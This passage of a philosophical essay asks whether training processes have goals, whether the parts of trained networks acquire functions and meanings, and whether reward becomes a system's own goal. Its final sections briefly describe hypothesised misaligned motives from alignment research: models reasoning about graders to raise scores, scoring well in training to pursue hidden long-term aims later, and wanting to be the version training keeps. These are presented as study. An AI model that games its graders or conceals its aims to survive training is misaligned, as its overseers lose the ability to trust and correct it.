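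Some learning rules don't follow the slope of any loss. Temporal-difference learning, a common method in reinforcement learning, estimates how good a situation is from the estimate for the situation that comes next. Suppose a light always comes before a tone, and the tone always comes before a pellet worth 1. If the program's estimates are *a* for the light and *b* for the tone, it might update them like this:

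- change in *a* = 0.1 × (*b* − *a*)
- change in *b* = 0.1 × (1 − *b*)

Both estimates end up at 1. If these changes were downhill steps on some smooth surface, raising *b* would change the slope in the *a* direction exactly as much as raising *a* changed the slope in the *b* direction. But *b* affects how *a* changes, while *a* has no effect on how *b* changes, so there is no such surface. In 1993 Etienne Barnard showed that temporal-difference learning in general is not gradient descent on any function.

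The process still has an aim by behavioural standards, because it reaches the same end from any starting estimates. In this example, the squared distance from the right answers, (*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)², falls at every step, though not by the steepest route. A process can therefore approach a definite end without following the gradient of a loss, so the gradient itself is a poor candidate for what gives training a goal.

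Adversarial training is further from having a single end. It trains two networks against each other, for example one that makes fake photographs and one that tries to tell them from real ones. In a minimal version, one program changes *x* to lower the product *x* × *y*, while another changes *y* to raise it. Starting from *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, the two numbers circle around zero and drift outwards by about half a per cent per step. Each program follows the gradient of its own loss, but the other program keeps changing that loss. We can say what each one is set up to reduce, but there is no single number that the whole process reduces. (Real adversarial training can settle down, but falling loss isn't what makes it do so.)

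### Does the goal belong only to the designer?

One response is that training has no goal of its own, and that people read their own goals into it. In *The Mountain in the Machine*, Kellogg (2021) studies the stories that textbooks and lectures use to explain gradient descent. In these stories, a lone traveller, who stands for the model in training, crosses a mountain landscape in search of the lowest point. They therefore assume that training has a goal. When Kellogg explains the loss without the traveller, the goal belongs to a person, because the loss is the difference between what "I want the model to return" and what it returns.

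On this view, low loss is a derived purpose, like a bottle cap's purpose of keeping water in. *Teleodynamic Learning* (ter Horst and Zambrano, 2026) similarly distinguishes goals imposed from outside from aims that arise within a system. Following Terrence Deacon's work on how purpose arises in nature, it classes plain gradient descent as merely "thermodynamic". The organisational view gives a related reason for calling the purpose derived, which is that the training program's survival does not depend on the loss.

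The view fits the shower floor well, and it also explains early stopping. If the purpose of training comes from the designer, it is usually to produce a model that works on new cases. Low loss is a means to that end, so the designer stops training when lowering it further no longer helps.

However, the origin of a standard does not settle whether a process is directed by it, as with a rat's inherited liking for sugar. Farmers bred sheepdogs to gather sheep, but a sheepdog will keep gathering them even when the farmer wants it to stop. So even if a designer wrote the loss, that does not show that the designer's goal is the only one.

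This reply removes an argument against training having a goal, but it doesn't show that training has one. With the dog, we have other evidence, such as how it behaves when the sheep scatter or someone shuts it out of the field. For training, we need a test that doesn't depend on who chose the loss and that the marble doesn't pass trivially.

### Would it have adapted?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

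The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, though ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, the mouse will start going left. The test also requires this adaptation to disappear if the mouse's choices stop having any effect, for example because the experimenter puts it on a random square whatever it chooses. This second condition excludes things that react to a change, but not because of what their behaviour brings about.

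A thermostat by itself fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold and makes the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. A trained model with frozen parameters generally doesn't change its policy when its actions start to have different effects, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the actions had had those effects during training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

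So the training, or the training and the model together, generally passes the test, but the frozen model alone generally doesn't. However, a frozen model may be able to learn about a change from its input and respond to it, in which case it could pass without further training.

Reinforcement learning passes the test most clearly because the consequences lie outside the program. It can adapt to a rewired lever box without anyone telling it about the change. Supervised training also passes both parts of the test if we count the loss as a consequence of the network's outputs. Different labels lead to different outputs, and if every output received the same loss, the gradient would be zero whatever the labels were. But supervised training adapts only when someone changes the labels or the loss. If a finished medical classifier turned out to harm patients, training on the same labels would still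 produce the same classifier.

The marble may pass as well. We can treat its resting place as its behaviour and its energy as the consequence. Tilting the bowl changes the energy at each place, and the marble comes to rest somewhere else. On a level surface, where its place makes no difference to its energy, it stays where it is. Kenton and colleagues require the variables in a model to be logically independent, and a defender could object that the marble's height is just part of its position. In training, by contrast, a programmer can change how the loss depends on the outputs without changing the network. The objection works for height but less well for energy, which also depends on gravity.

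*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) identifies a more general weakness. The test relies on a distinction between ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, and "mechanisms", which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another. A diagram can represent the same causal facts with or without mechanisms, but the test finds an agent only when the diagram includes them.

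MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score for how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain outcome than by assuming that it acts at random. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. The score avoids the problem with mechanisms but not the problem with the marble. If a seesaw tips left or right at random, a marble on it always rolls to the lower end, so it would score 0.69 for reaching that end, more than the less reliable mouse. They treat the score as evidence about goal-directedness, not as what goal-directedness consists in.

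The number of goals can also depend on how finely we describe a system. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues apply the test to this system and find two agents, an actor that pursues high ratings and a critic that pursues accurate predictions. A coarser description of the same system contains one agent pursuing reward.

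### What each account implies

The accounts give different answers about the training process, and several that find a goal don't identify it as low loss.

| Account | Is training on a fixed loss goal-directed? | Towards what? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence and plasticity | Yes, but so is the marble | A nearby low point, and at the edge of stability also a certain sharpness |
| Negative feedback | Yes, when an error controls the next step | Outputs that match the labels |
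| Independent parts that compensate | Yes, because the calculation of the slope can fail separately | A point where the slope is zero |
| Stored program | Yes, or only by analogy because people made it | Whatever the stored labels and loss specify |
| Adaptation to changed consequences | Yes, if the loss counts as a consequence | Low loss |
| Derived purpose | Only in the sense that people use it for something | A model that works on new cases |
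| Belief and desire | No | – |
| Self-maintenance | No | – |

McShea's full theory is harder to apply than his two behavioural signs, because it requires a physical field that surrounds the thing it directs. The loss landscape is not a physical object. The program calculates the slope at one point at a time, and the rest of the landscape exists only as values the program could have calculated. The stored training data are physical and stay the same during training, but they direct the parameters only through the program that reads the data.

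The selected-effects theory applies differently to gradient descent as a method and to a single training run. Engineers have tried many ways to train networks and kept gradient descent because it produced models that worked. On Garson's version of the theory, which doesn't require copying, the method could therefore have the function of producing such models, if rival methods compete closely enough to form a population. A single run has no such history, but it can inherit the function from the method, much as a heart inherits its function from earlier hearts. The run would then fail at that function if it reached a very low loss but produced a useless model.

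## Do the parts of a trained network acquire functions and meanings?

Even if a training run has no goal of its own, the parts of the resulting network could have functions, as hearts do. If teleosemantics is correct that what an internal state represents depends on its function, those parts might also have meanings.

### From function to meaning

When something small and dark moves past a frog, cells in its visual system fire and the frog snaps. The firing carries information about flies, because most small dark things that move near frogs are flies. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, but smoke without fire is not a mistake. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) uses the familiar case of a frog that does make a mistake, by shooting out its tongue at a speck of dirt. We can say that the frog has mistaken the dirt for a fly because its visual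 system evolved by helping its ancestors catch flies. The signal's function sets a standard of correctness, and the signal represents whatever has to be there for it to meet that standard.

Philosophers disagree about what the frog's signal means. Millikan looks at what the rest of the frog does with the signal. Snapping helped ancestral frogs only when food reached their stomachs, so on her view the signal means something like "frog food here". Neander looks instead at what the visual system responds to. On her view, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, toads' visual states evolved to fire at small, dark, moving objects and therefore represent such objects. Fodor thought evolutionary history could not settle the question. As Cappelen and Dever explain in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), if all the flies around a frog, and only the flies, are small, dark, flying things, then a mechanism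 for catching flies is also a mechanism for catching small, dark, flying things.

The answers differ when an experimenter rolls a black bead past the frog and the frog snaps at it. For Millikan, the signal is false because a bead is not food. For Neander, it is true, and the frog stays hungry because a true signal led to a useless action. As with the rat that ate red things, both sides can agree about what makes the cells fire and why frogs have them. The choice between them seems to depend on what we want to explain. Neander's reading suits research on how the visual system works, and Millikan's suits the question of why snapping usually gets the frog food.

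Neural networks raise the same problem. Suppose that every cow in a set of training photographs stands on grass, and that one part of the network responds to green texture and makes the answer "cow" more probable. The trained network is then shown an empty lawn and answers "cow". On Neander's approach, that part has correctly registered grass and the mistake happens later in the network, whereas on Millikan's, the part itself has wrongly signalled a cow.

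### Can learning supply the function?

A frog inherits its visual system, but an ordinary network starts with random parameters, so the network's parts can have functions only if learning creates them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that learning from feedback can establish functions just as natural selection does. On his account, producing an outcome can be a system's function if the system does so reliably and behaves as it does because that kind of outcome had good results in the past. A rat's learned lever pressing meets this condition.

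Goldstein and Levinstein apply the same idea to a network's weights, which set the strength of its connections. They hold that the function of an arrangement of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Gradient descent doesn't test arrangements and keep the best, so we need to ask whether a single weight has its value because of what it does.

A tiny network can learn what Garson and Papineau's rat learned, that red things are edible and blue ones are not. It has one input that is 1 when a red thing is in view and 0 otherwise, and another input for blue. It predicts food as follows:

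prediction = *r* × red + *b* × blue

The right answer is 1 for food and 0 for no food, and the loss is the squared error. Both weights start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. Given a red thing, the network predicts 0.5, which is too low. The slope for *r* is −1, so *r* rises to 0.6, while *b* doesn't change because the blue input is 0. A blue thing then lowers *b* to 0.4. After ten examples of each colour, *r* is about 0.95 and *b* about 0.05.

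The connection from red is strong because strengthening it improved the predictions when red things were in view. This explains the connection's strength by its effect, much like the explanation of the rat's surviving synapse. The right answers can reasonably count as feedback, and if so, the connection meets Shea's condition. A stricter theorist could require training to have tested the weight's present value before keeping it, but hardly any weight would meet that requirement.

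Weights do not reproduce either, but Garson's version of the theory doesn't require them to. It requires the items to affect each other's chances, and here *r* and *b* never do. However, connections often interact in a larger network. Suppose that after *r* has reached 0.95, we add a third input for round things, with a weight of 0, and all red things are round from then on. The prediction is already nearly right, so little error remains to correct, and the new weight grows only to about 0.03. Roundness predicts food as well as redness does, but the older connection has kept the new one small. Psychologists find the same effect in animals and call it blocking. Real networks have many inputs active at once, so Garson's requirement may exclude less of their training than the two-colour example suggests.

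A larger example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3, without providing the rules or a board. Goldstein and Levinstein recount that the researchers then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to identify from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Because a sufficiently complex probe might have computed the board from a record of the moves, the researchers also altered the activity that seemed to represent a square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

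The experiment shows that the network uses this activity. Training probably produced it because legal moves depend on where the pieces are, so keeping track of the board is a good way to predict the next move. On a teleosemantic view, the activity would then have the function of tracking the squares, and it would misrepresent the board whenever it got a square wrong.

### Does a language model's training reach the world?

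Most text does not come with a board against which we could check a model's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about anything beyond other numbers. They reject the answer that the numbers are about the world because they resemble it in structure. Language models do arrange colour words roughly by how similar the colours are, but such correspondences are too easy to find, since almost any large collection of states matches something.

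They instead set two conditions for a state to represent something. The state needs a causal-informational link to what it represents, like the link between a neuron's firing and the edge of an object in view. It also needs a history of selection or learning that gives it the function of carrying that information.

The link can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read what others say about it. A language model receives text from people who have experienced the world directly or learned about it from others who had. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat the model as a further step in a chain of testimony. The model depends on people for its information, but it doesn't follow that its states have meaning only when somebody interprets them.

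It is harder to show that language models have the required history. A model's first and longest stage of training rewards it for predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and whether a prediction is right depends only on the text. For this reason, Butlin doubted in 2021 that language models' outputs were meaningful, though he has since modified his view. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training on human feedback is the best candidate for giving a model a function that involves the world. In this stage, people rank several of the model's responses, usually by criteria that include honesty. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Since a true answer can earn a better ranking than a false one, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires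 the function of producing true statements.

A frog cannot live on black beads, however much they look like flies, but a false answer that convinces the people ranking responses earns the same reward as a true one. If most of them believe a myth, training will favour the myth. So the function might be to produce what these people approve of rather than what is true. Someone who thinks the function is to produce true answers can reply that when people check the facts, the truth does explain the ranking, because they would have ranked the responses differently had the facts been different. This reply is convincing for a question about the population of France, but much less so for questions that nobody involved could check.

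By the same reasoning, Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that CLIP, a model that learns which captions go with which pictures, has a function of this kind. It processes images, but its training sets no standard beyond matching pairs. They also doubt that putting a language model in a robot helps if the robot's successes and failures never change the model. On their view, such a function depends on whether the system is trained to get things right about the world, so a camera or a body is neither enough nor required.

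Goldstein and Levinstein's account does not require a second stage. Predicting the next word of a physics textbook is easier for a model that has learned some physics, so training on prediction can favour states that track the world because they improve prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept something similar for games, where a network may have to learn the rules to predict the moves. The same reasoning seems to apply beyond games. If tracking a board can become a function because it helps prediction, so can tracking which cities are in Portugal. The part of CLIP that responds to dogs could likewise acquire the function of detecting them, because dogs explain both the pictures and the captions.

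Grindrod objects to both positions. He finds it odd that a relatively small amount of extra training should give a model's words meaning, when GPT-3 already wrote impressive text without it. He also imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would predict that language just as well as a real one, so successful prediction cannot be enough for meaning.

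The size of the extra training is a weak objection to a historical account, since a short history of the right kind can create a function. The artificial language is a stronger objection. But "Lisbon" often appears near "Portugal" in real text because of where Lisbon is, while no such fact about the world explains the patterns in the artificial language. Two models could then go through the same kind of training and differ in what their states are for. The drawback is that we could not always discover the difference by examining the models. This worry applies to some extent even to Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, permitting some strings of moves and forbidding others, so the network might be tracking a grammar rather than a board.

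Grindrod himself thinks that a model's words, like a speaker's, can mean something because they belong to an existing language. He therefore proposes that we stop looking for meaning inside the model. He may be right about the text a model produces, but this leaves open whether any of the model's parts represent anything.

It is also hard to say what counts as a "part". In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that text can connect a model to the world but accuses Coelho Mollo and Millière of "referential atomism", which treats reference as a link between one expression and one thing. A model has to use context to tell Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Rhee replaces the single link with a "referential profile": the descriptions, inferences, social uses and corrections through which people settle on a topic. Training turns the traces of these profiles in text into numerical relations,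 which are spread over many weights and can overlap with the relations for other things.

This makes it harder to assign a function to each part, because a single weight may contribute to thousands of profiles. A teleosemantic theory can instead assign functions to patterns of activity, as the Othello example does. Rhee also argues that we find out what other people refer to from how they use words, not by inspecting their minds. That is true of our evidence for reference, but a teleosemanticist wants to explain what referring to Paris consists in. Rhee's profiles include practices of correction, so we still need to know what makes a correction right.

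### Is a language model only a next-word predictor?

A language model may do more than predict text, even if its parts have functions because they helped it predict text. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) quote the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who calls next-word prediction "an engineering fact" about what such a model does. They reply that someone this strict could go further and say that the model only multiplies numbers. Nobody settles for that description, because the training program adjusted the multiplications to predict words. Engineers later adjust the model to answer questions and give advice, so by the same reasoning it has become more than a predictor.

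Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the point with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it, and it became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds and sold it as one. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it lubricate better, so they conclude that it is still only a water displacer. On this test, a product gains a new function when it is redesigned for a new use, but not from the use alone. A model that has only been through its first stage of training resembles WD-40 if people happen to use it for writing poems, while a model that engineers have trained further on ratings of its answers resembles Play-Doh.

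Their other argument comes from biology. A "selfish" genetic element can spread by making extra copies of itself even when this disrupts the genome it belongs to. Some biologists held that selection acts only on genes, but explaining such cases requires following selection on both the gene and the genome. Similarly, the model assembles its output token by token, but the organisation of sentences and paragraphs also needs explaining. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone doesn't explain why only the second can describe how to whisk an egg.

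Shanahan could answer that one of them predicts baseball text and the other predicts baking text. The comparison with genes also fits the first stage of training poorly, because the loss scores each token and nothing selects whole paragraphs. Later training on feedback about complete responses adds a second level, since a response can be good even if each of its words was fairly unlikely. So both arguments are strongest for models that have had this further training.

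In 2023 there was good evidence that language models' older function, predicting the next word, still affected how well they did other tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) recommended thinking of a language model as a next-word predictor that people use to solve problems, and they used this view to predict where it would make mistakes. They gave GPT-4 sentences in a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding rule is the same for every sentence, but GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of sentences correctly when the answer was a likely piece of English and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97 per cent for likely answers and 53 per cent for unlikely ones.

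Familiar tasks were easier too. A cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places is over a hundred times more common on the internet than one that shifts each letter by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not having been planned when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

These results come from older models. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. So further training had reduced the effect of the first stage of training without removing it.

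We can't tell from the errors alone what the model is for. McCoy and colleagues compare them to human back pain, which biologists have traced to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Our spines now support us upright, but imperfectly because of that history. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse is an error only by the standard of decoding, and it is quite good as a piece of likely English. McCoy and colleagues left the later stages of training out of their analysis, so they could show that the first function influenced the model but not that it was the model's only function.

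### Whose functions are they?

One objection is that a network's parts have only derived purposes, which come from its designers. Cappelen and Dever face this question when they ask how an AI system could say something about a person rather than just produce a name and a label.

Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that a bank uses to assess loans. It outputs "Lucie is high risk". Cappelen and Dever suggest that an internal act counts as predication, or attributing a property to something, if its function is to give rise to judgements that guide action. They illustrate this with wasps that learn to find landmines. A trainer puts sugar with the explosive TNT, and the wasps learn to fly to whatever smells of TNT. A wasp classes an object as smelling of TNT by flying to it. Similarly, some state inside SmartCredit might predicate riskiness of Lucie because of its function.

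Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources for such a function, without choosing between them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the AI system, and the goals of the people and the system taken together. Survival seems the weakest candidate for SmartCredit because, although its outputs might keep the bank from deleting it, nothing in its training has to depend on that.

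Another of their examples suggests that the designers' intentions are insufficient too. A programmer first trains a system to predict which borrowers will default, then trains it to reduce the money lost, since some defaults cost more than others. The new system might miss five bad loans of £2,000 where the old one missed one of £100,000. It makes more mistakes about who will default, but if its function is now to detect costly defaults, it has improved. Finally, the programmer stops specifying what the system should detect and uses the bank's overall financial health as the only feedback. Profits rise, but nobody can say what feature of an application a "yes" now indicates.

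In that last version, the programmer intended the result but not the parts. If some part of the system responds to a combination of income and interest rates, it does so because this helped the bank, not because anyone intended it. Similarly, the farmer who bred sheepdogs had no opinion about the muscles in their ears, but those muscles may have become better at turning the ears because this helped the dogs notice wolves. The designer chose low loss as the test, but the history of training explains why each part is as it is. Even if every function in the network is derived, because it serves an end that someone else set, the standard still applies, as it does to the rat, whose liking for sugar was inherited.

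### Swampman and the lucky network

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a freak event in a swamp that creates an exact physical copy of a man. The copy, Swampman, walks and talks as the man would, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. As Cappelen and Dever note, he has no selected functions, so teleosemantics seems to imply that none of his states mean anything. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the theory.

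Ordinary copies of a trained network, unlike Swampman, can inherit functions as hearts do. When a company copies a model to a thousand computers, the weights in each copy have their values because the original had them, and the original got them from training. A network would be like Swampman if its weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of a trained network exactly. Even for the 90-parameter network that learned a sine wave, with 16 bits for each parameter, the chance of this is about one in 10⁴³³.

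If it did happen, the two files would be identical. The networks would give the same answers to every question, and a probe would read the same board from both. Yet teleosemantics implies that the states of one represent the board and those of the other represent nothing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use meaning to predict what a network will do, because the two networks would behave identically despite differing in meaning.

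A defender can reply that some ordinary properties also depend on history. A burn from a lamp may be identical to a burn from the sun, but it isn't sunburn. The history also explains why the trained network's states match the board, which the file alone does not, whereas in the lucky network the match is a coincidence. This reply makes the theory more reasonable as an account of why representations succeed, but it doesn't remove the awkwardness about prediction. Shea's condition softens the result a little, since Swampman would start to acquire functions as soon as he learned from feedback, though a lucky network with frozen weights would not.

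### Does a thing with functions have a good of its own?

Drought is bad for an oak, although the oak presumably feels nothing. Some environmental philosophers conclude that plants, unlike rocks, have a good of their own. In 2013 John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued that this good rests on selection. On their account, an oak's roots and leaves have ends because of what they did for earlier oaks, and the oak's good consists in meeting those ends. Organisms made by synthetic biologists can have a good of their own too, because human design doesn't prevent them from having a history of selection.

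Artefacts can also be selected for their effects. Manufacturers keep some can opener designs and drop others because of how well they open cans. Basl and Sandler accepted that ordinary artefacts therefore have a good of their own, so rust would be bad for the can opener as well as for its owner. By the same argument, a trained network would have a good of its own, since its parts have their present form because of their effects on the loss, and damage to its weights would be bad for it.

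Someone who finds this absurd can reject the step about selection. Defenders of the organisational view would say that drought is bad for the oak because the oak maintains itself. Can openers and networks don't maintain themselves, so on this view nothing is bad for them. But the view again faces the difficulties about candle flames and salmon.

One could also say that the ends of artefacts are really their users' ends, but bananas show that users' ends are hard to separate from a thing's own. Growers kept seedless plants because people dislike seeds, so seedlessness serves the eater, but drought still seems bad for the plant itself. One could answer that the plant, unlike a can opener, also has a much older history of natural selection. Basl and Sandler could then ask why it should matter how old a history of selection is, or whether a breeder was involved, if selection is what gives a thing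 a good of its own.

One could also accept the conclusion but deny that it has moral weight. A can opener might have a good without anyone having a reason to promote it. That would fit common sense, but environmental philosophers who argue that we should protect oaks because oaks have a good would then need a further argument.

The most direct reply is that having a function is different from having a good. The male redback spider somersaults into the female's jaws while they mate, and she often eats him. Males that did this fathered more young, so on the selected-effects theory the somersault has a function, and it succeeds when she eats him. Hardly anyone would say that being eaten is good for the male. If it isn't, every part of a network could have the function of lowering the loss without low loss being good for the network.

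## Does a system trained towards a target adopt that target as its own goal?

A heart has a function but doesn't pursue anything, and the same could be true of a trained network whose parts all have functions. Butlin argues that some trained networks do have goals, depending on how engineers trained them. His example of a network without goals is AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet gave each category a probability for a photograph, and gradient descent then adjusted its weights to make the right label more probable.

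After AlexNet is trained on many photographs of pandas, some pattern of activity in it correlates with pandas and makes it answer "panda". The pattern came to have this effect because of the correlation, so AlexNet meets Dretske's three conditions for action, as does the bird that learned to eat red pellets. Butlin takes this as evidence that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet isn't trying to achieve anything by labelling a panda.

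### Learning from what happens next

For Butlin, it matters that AlexNet's training feedback gives the right answer for each photograph, and that AlexNet's own answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. An action that brings no immediate reward can therefore be the best one available, because of what it makes possible later. Butlin calls the value an action has for this reason its instrumental value. He proposes that a system is an agent, with goals, if and only if it learned to select its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value.

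Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, shows how a process can be sensitive in this way. The program stores a number, *Q*, for each action in each situation, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each action it makes this update:

new *Q* = old *Q* + learning rate × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next situation − old *Q*)

The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose a game offers a gem worth 1, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth 10. All the *Q* values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. If the program takes the key and opens the chest in each of four games, its estimates change as follows.

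| Game | *Q* for taking the key | *Q* for opening the chest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

In the first game, only opening the chest gains value. In the second, taking the key leads to a situation whose best action is now worth 5, so taking the key gains 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. That is more than the gem can be worth, although taking the key has never itself produced a reward. In a longer game, value would pass back along the chain of actions in the same way.

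Monte Carlo control reaches a similar result without using the value of the next situation. The program plays many games with a fixed policy, records the total reward that followed each choice, and averages the totals. Then it changes its policy to favour the choices with the best averages, and repeats. It never records that the key leads to the chest, but games in which it took the key have higher totals because the key led there. Butlin considers this sufficient for agency.

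Butlin doesn't generally count programs that solve bandit problems as having goals. In these problems, several actions yield rewards at different rates, and the program has to find the best one. Nothing it does changes the situation it faces next, so there is no instrumental value to learn. The program that learned to press a lever rather than a button was solving a bandit problem, so on his account it had no goal.

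This seems odd given the evidence from rats. A rat in a box with one lever faces something close to a bandit problem, and the devaluation test shows that it may be pressing the lever to get the pellet. But a Q-learning program would fail that test, as any model-free learner does. Butlin uses "goal" to mean a standard that applies to a whole system because of how it learned. The system's actions succeed or fail according to whether they contribute to reward over an episode. He says explicitly that this is not what psychologists mean by goal-directed behaviour.

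### Do language models have goals in this sense?

In its first stage of training, a language model resembles AlexNet because its prediction of the next word doesn't affect the text it sees next. Once people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it has never learned to choose a word for its effect on what it could write afterwards. Butlin concludes that a model at this stage isn't an agent, however fluent it is.

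Reinforcement learning can change this, depending on what we count as an output. When a rater scores a complete answer, the reward depends on the whole sequence of words. If we count each word as an output, choosing a word can have instrumental value, because it affects what the model reads before choosing the next one. If we count the whole answer as one output, and it doesn't affect the next question, the model faces a bandit problem.

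Long tasks remove most of this ambiguity. In 2025 and 2026, companies were using reinforcement learning to train models on tasks such as repairing software, in which the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next. Opening a file brings no reward by itself, but the model may need its contents to pass the tests at the end. The training methods often spread credit for the final score over every step, much as Monte Carlo control does. Models trained this way therefore have goals in Butlin's sense. On his account, they keep those goals after engineers freeze their weights, because the history that produced an output determines whether it is an action.

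### A copy with no goals

On Butlin's account, only a system's history matters, so two systems that behave identically can differ in whether they have goals. He considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner. Engineers record which action the original takes in each situation and train the network to produce the same action. If the training succeeds, the copy takes the key and opens the chest just as the original does. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, because its training depended only on whether its actions matched the recorded ones.

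The two would behave differently if someone emptied the chests and let both continue training. The original would gradually stop taking keys, while the copy would keep taking them until somebody gave it new examples. But this is a difference between the training processes, and it disappears once both networks are frozen. Butlin still counts the frozen original as an agent and the frozen copy as a mere mimic, although we couldn't distinguish them by their behavior.

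Butlin does not rely on what happens inside a system at the moment it acts, because neither AlexNet nor a simple Q-learning program does much reasoning before it produces an output, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a theory based on present reasoning. However, the instrumental value of keys also helps explain the copy's behaviour, because the recorded examples would not have included keys if keys had been useless. Butlin regards this as a fact about where the data came from, not about how the copy learned.

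An apprentice baker might likewise rest the dough only because the master does. Resting the dough has a purpose, which the apprentice has inherited without knowing it, but we would hesitate to say that the apprentice is pursuing it. This supports Butlin's verdict on the copy, but it also counts against his verdict on the original, since a simple Q-learning program doesn't know what the key is for either. His distinction is a reasonable way to decide which standard applies to a system's behaviour, but for predicting what a system will do, it separates cases that should be grouped together.

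### Is reward what the system wants?

According to Butlin, a reinforcement learner has a goal, and that goal is reward because the system learned from reward. But what guides the system now might be something else. When a network carries out its own internal search, Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of matching its objective to the training objective "inner alignment".

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward usually doesn't become the goal of the system it trains. He compared reward to a chisel. If a trainer rewards a robot for picking up rubbish, the reward strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish, moving towards it and putting it in a bin. It doesn't have to strengthen any thoughts about reward, and the robot may not have had any. In the lever-pressing program, for example, reward appeared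 in the formula that changed θ, but the policy consisted of θ alone, so nothing in the policy referred to reward.

Turner's essay argues that selecting systems that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce systems that want reward, since evolution selected for leaving descendants without producing animals that care about little else. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If reward comes only from reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in sight, training favours systems that seek the object or seek red things as much as systems that seek reward.

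Turner's argument is mainly about methods that adjust a policy directly. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post asking for proofs or experiments, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for some algorithms, such as R-Max, another of Butlin's examples. R-Max is a model-based learner that chooses actions by calculating which sequence has the highest expected reward, so it pursues the same reward it was trained on, as long as its model is accurate.

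Language models raise a different difficulty because they have read about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning begins. A model can therefore produce the thought "the grader will probably check this", and if that thought leads to better scores, training will make it more common. Turner had supposed that a system early in training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce, as children come to care about their friends before they have heard of the brain's reward system. He has since accepted that training can reinforce such thoughts in language models, but he still doubts that ordinary training will produce systems that put the reward signal above everything else.

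Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, argues that the rival predictions share one principle, which is that training favours any pattern of thought if the resulting behaviour causes training to keep that pattern. This can favour a wish for reward, a collection of habits reinforced by training, or almost any long-term aim, since a system might score well now in order to pursue its aim later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is simple and needs no extra reasoning about why a high score would be useful. But similar motives, such as wanting to be the version of the model that training keeps, share these advantages.

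We can't tell which motive a system has from its behaviour in training. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, motives that produce almost the same behaviour in training can lead to very different results afterwards. The paper also says that the selection principle leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives. People's wants change in this way without any new reward. In an example from slides by de Font Reaulx, someone wants a doughnut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less. On this view, reward is evidence about what is valuable, and a system can learn from it without aiming at it.

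### Running past the coin

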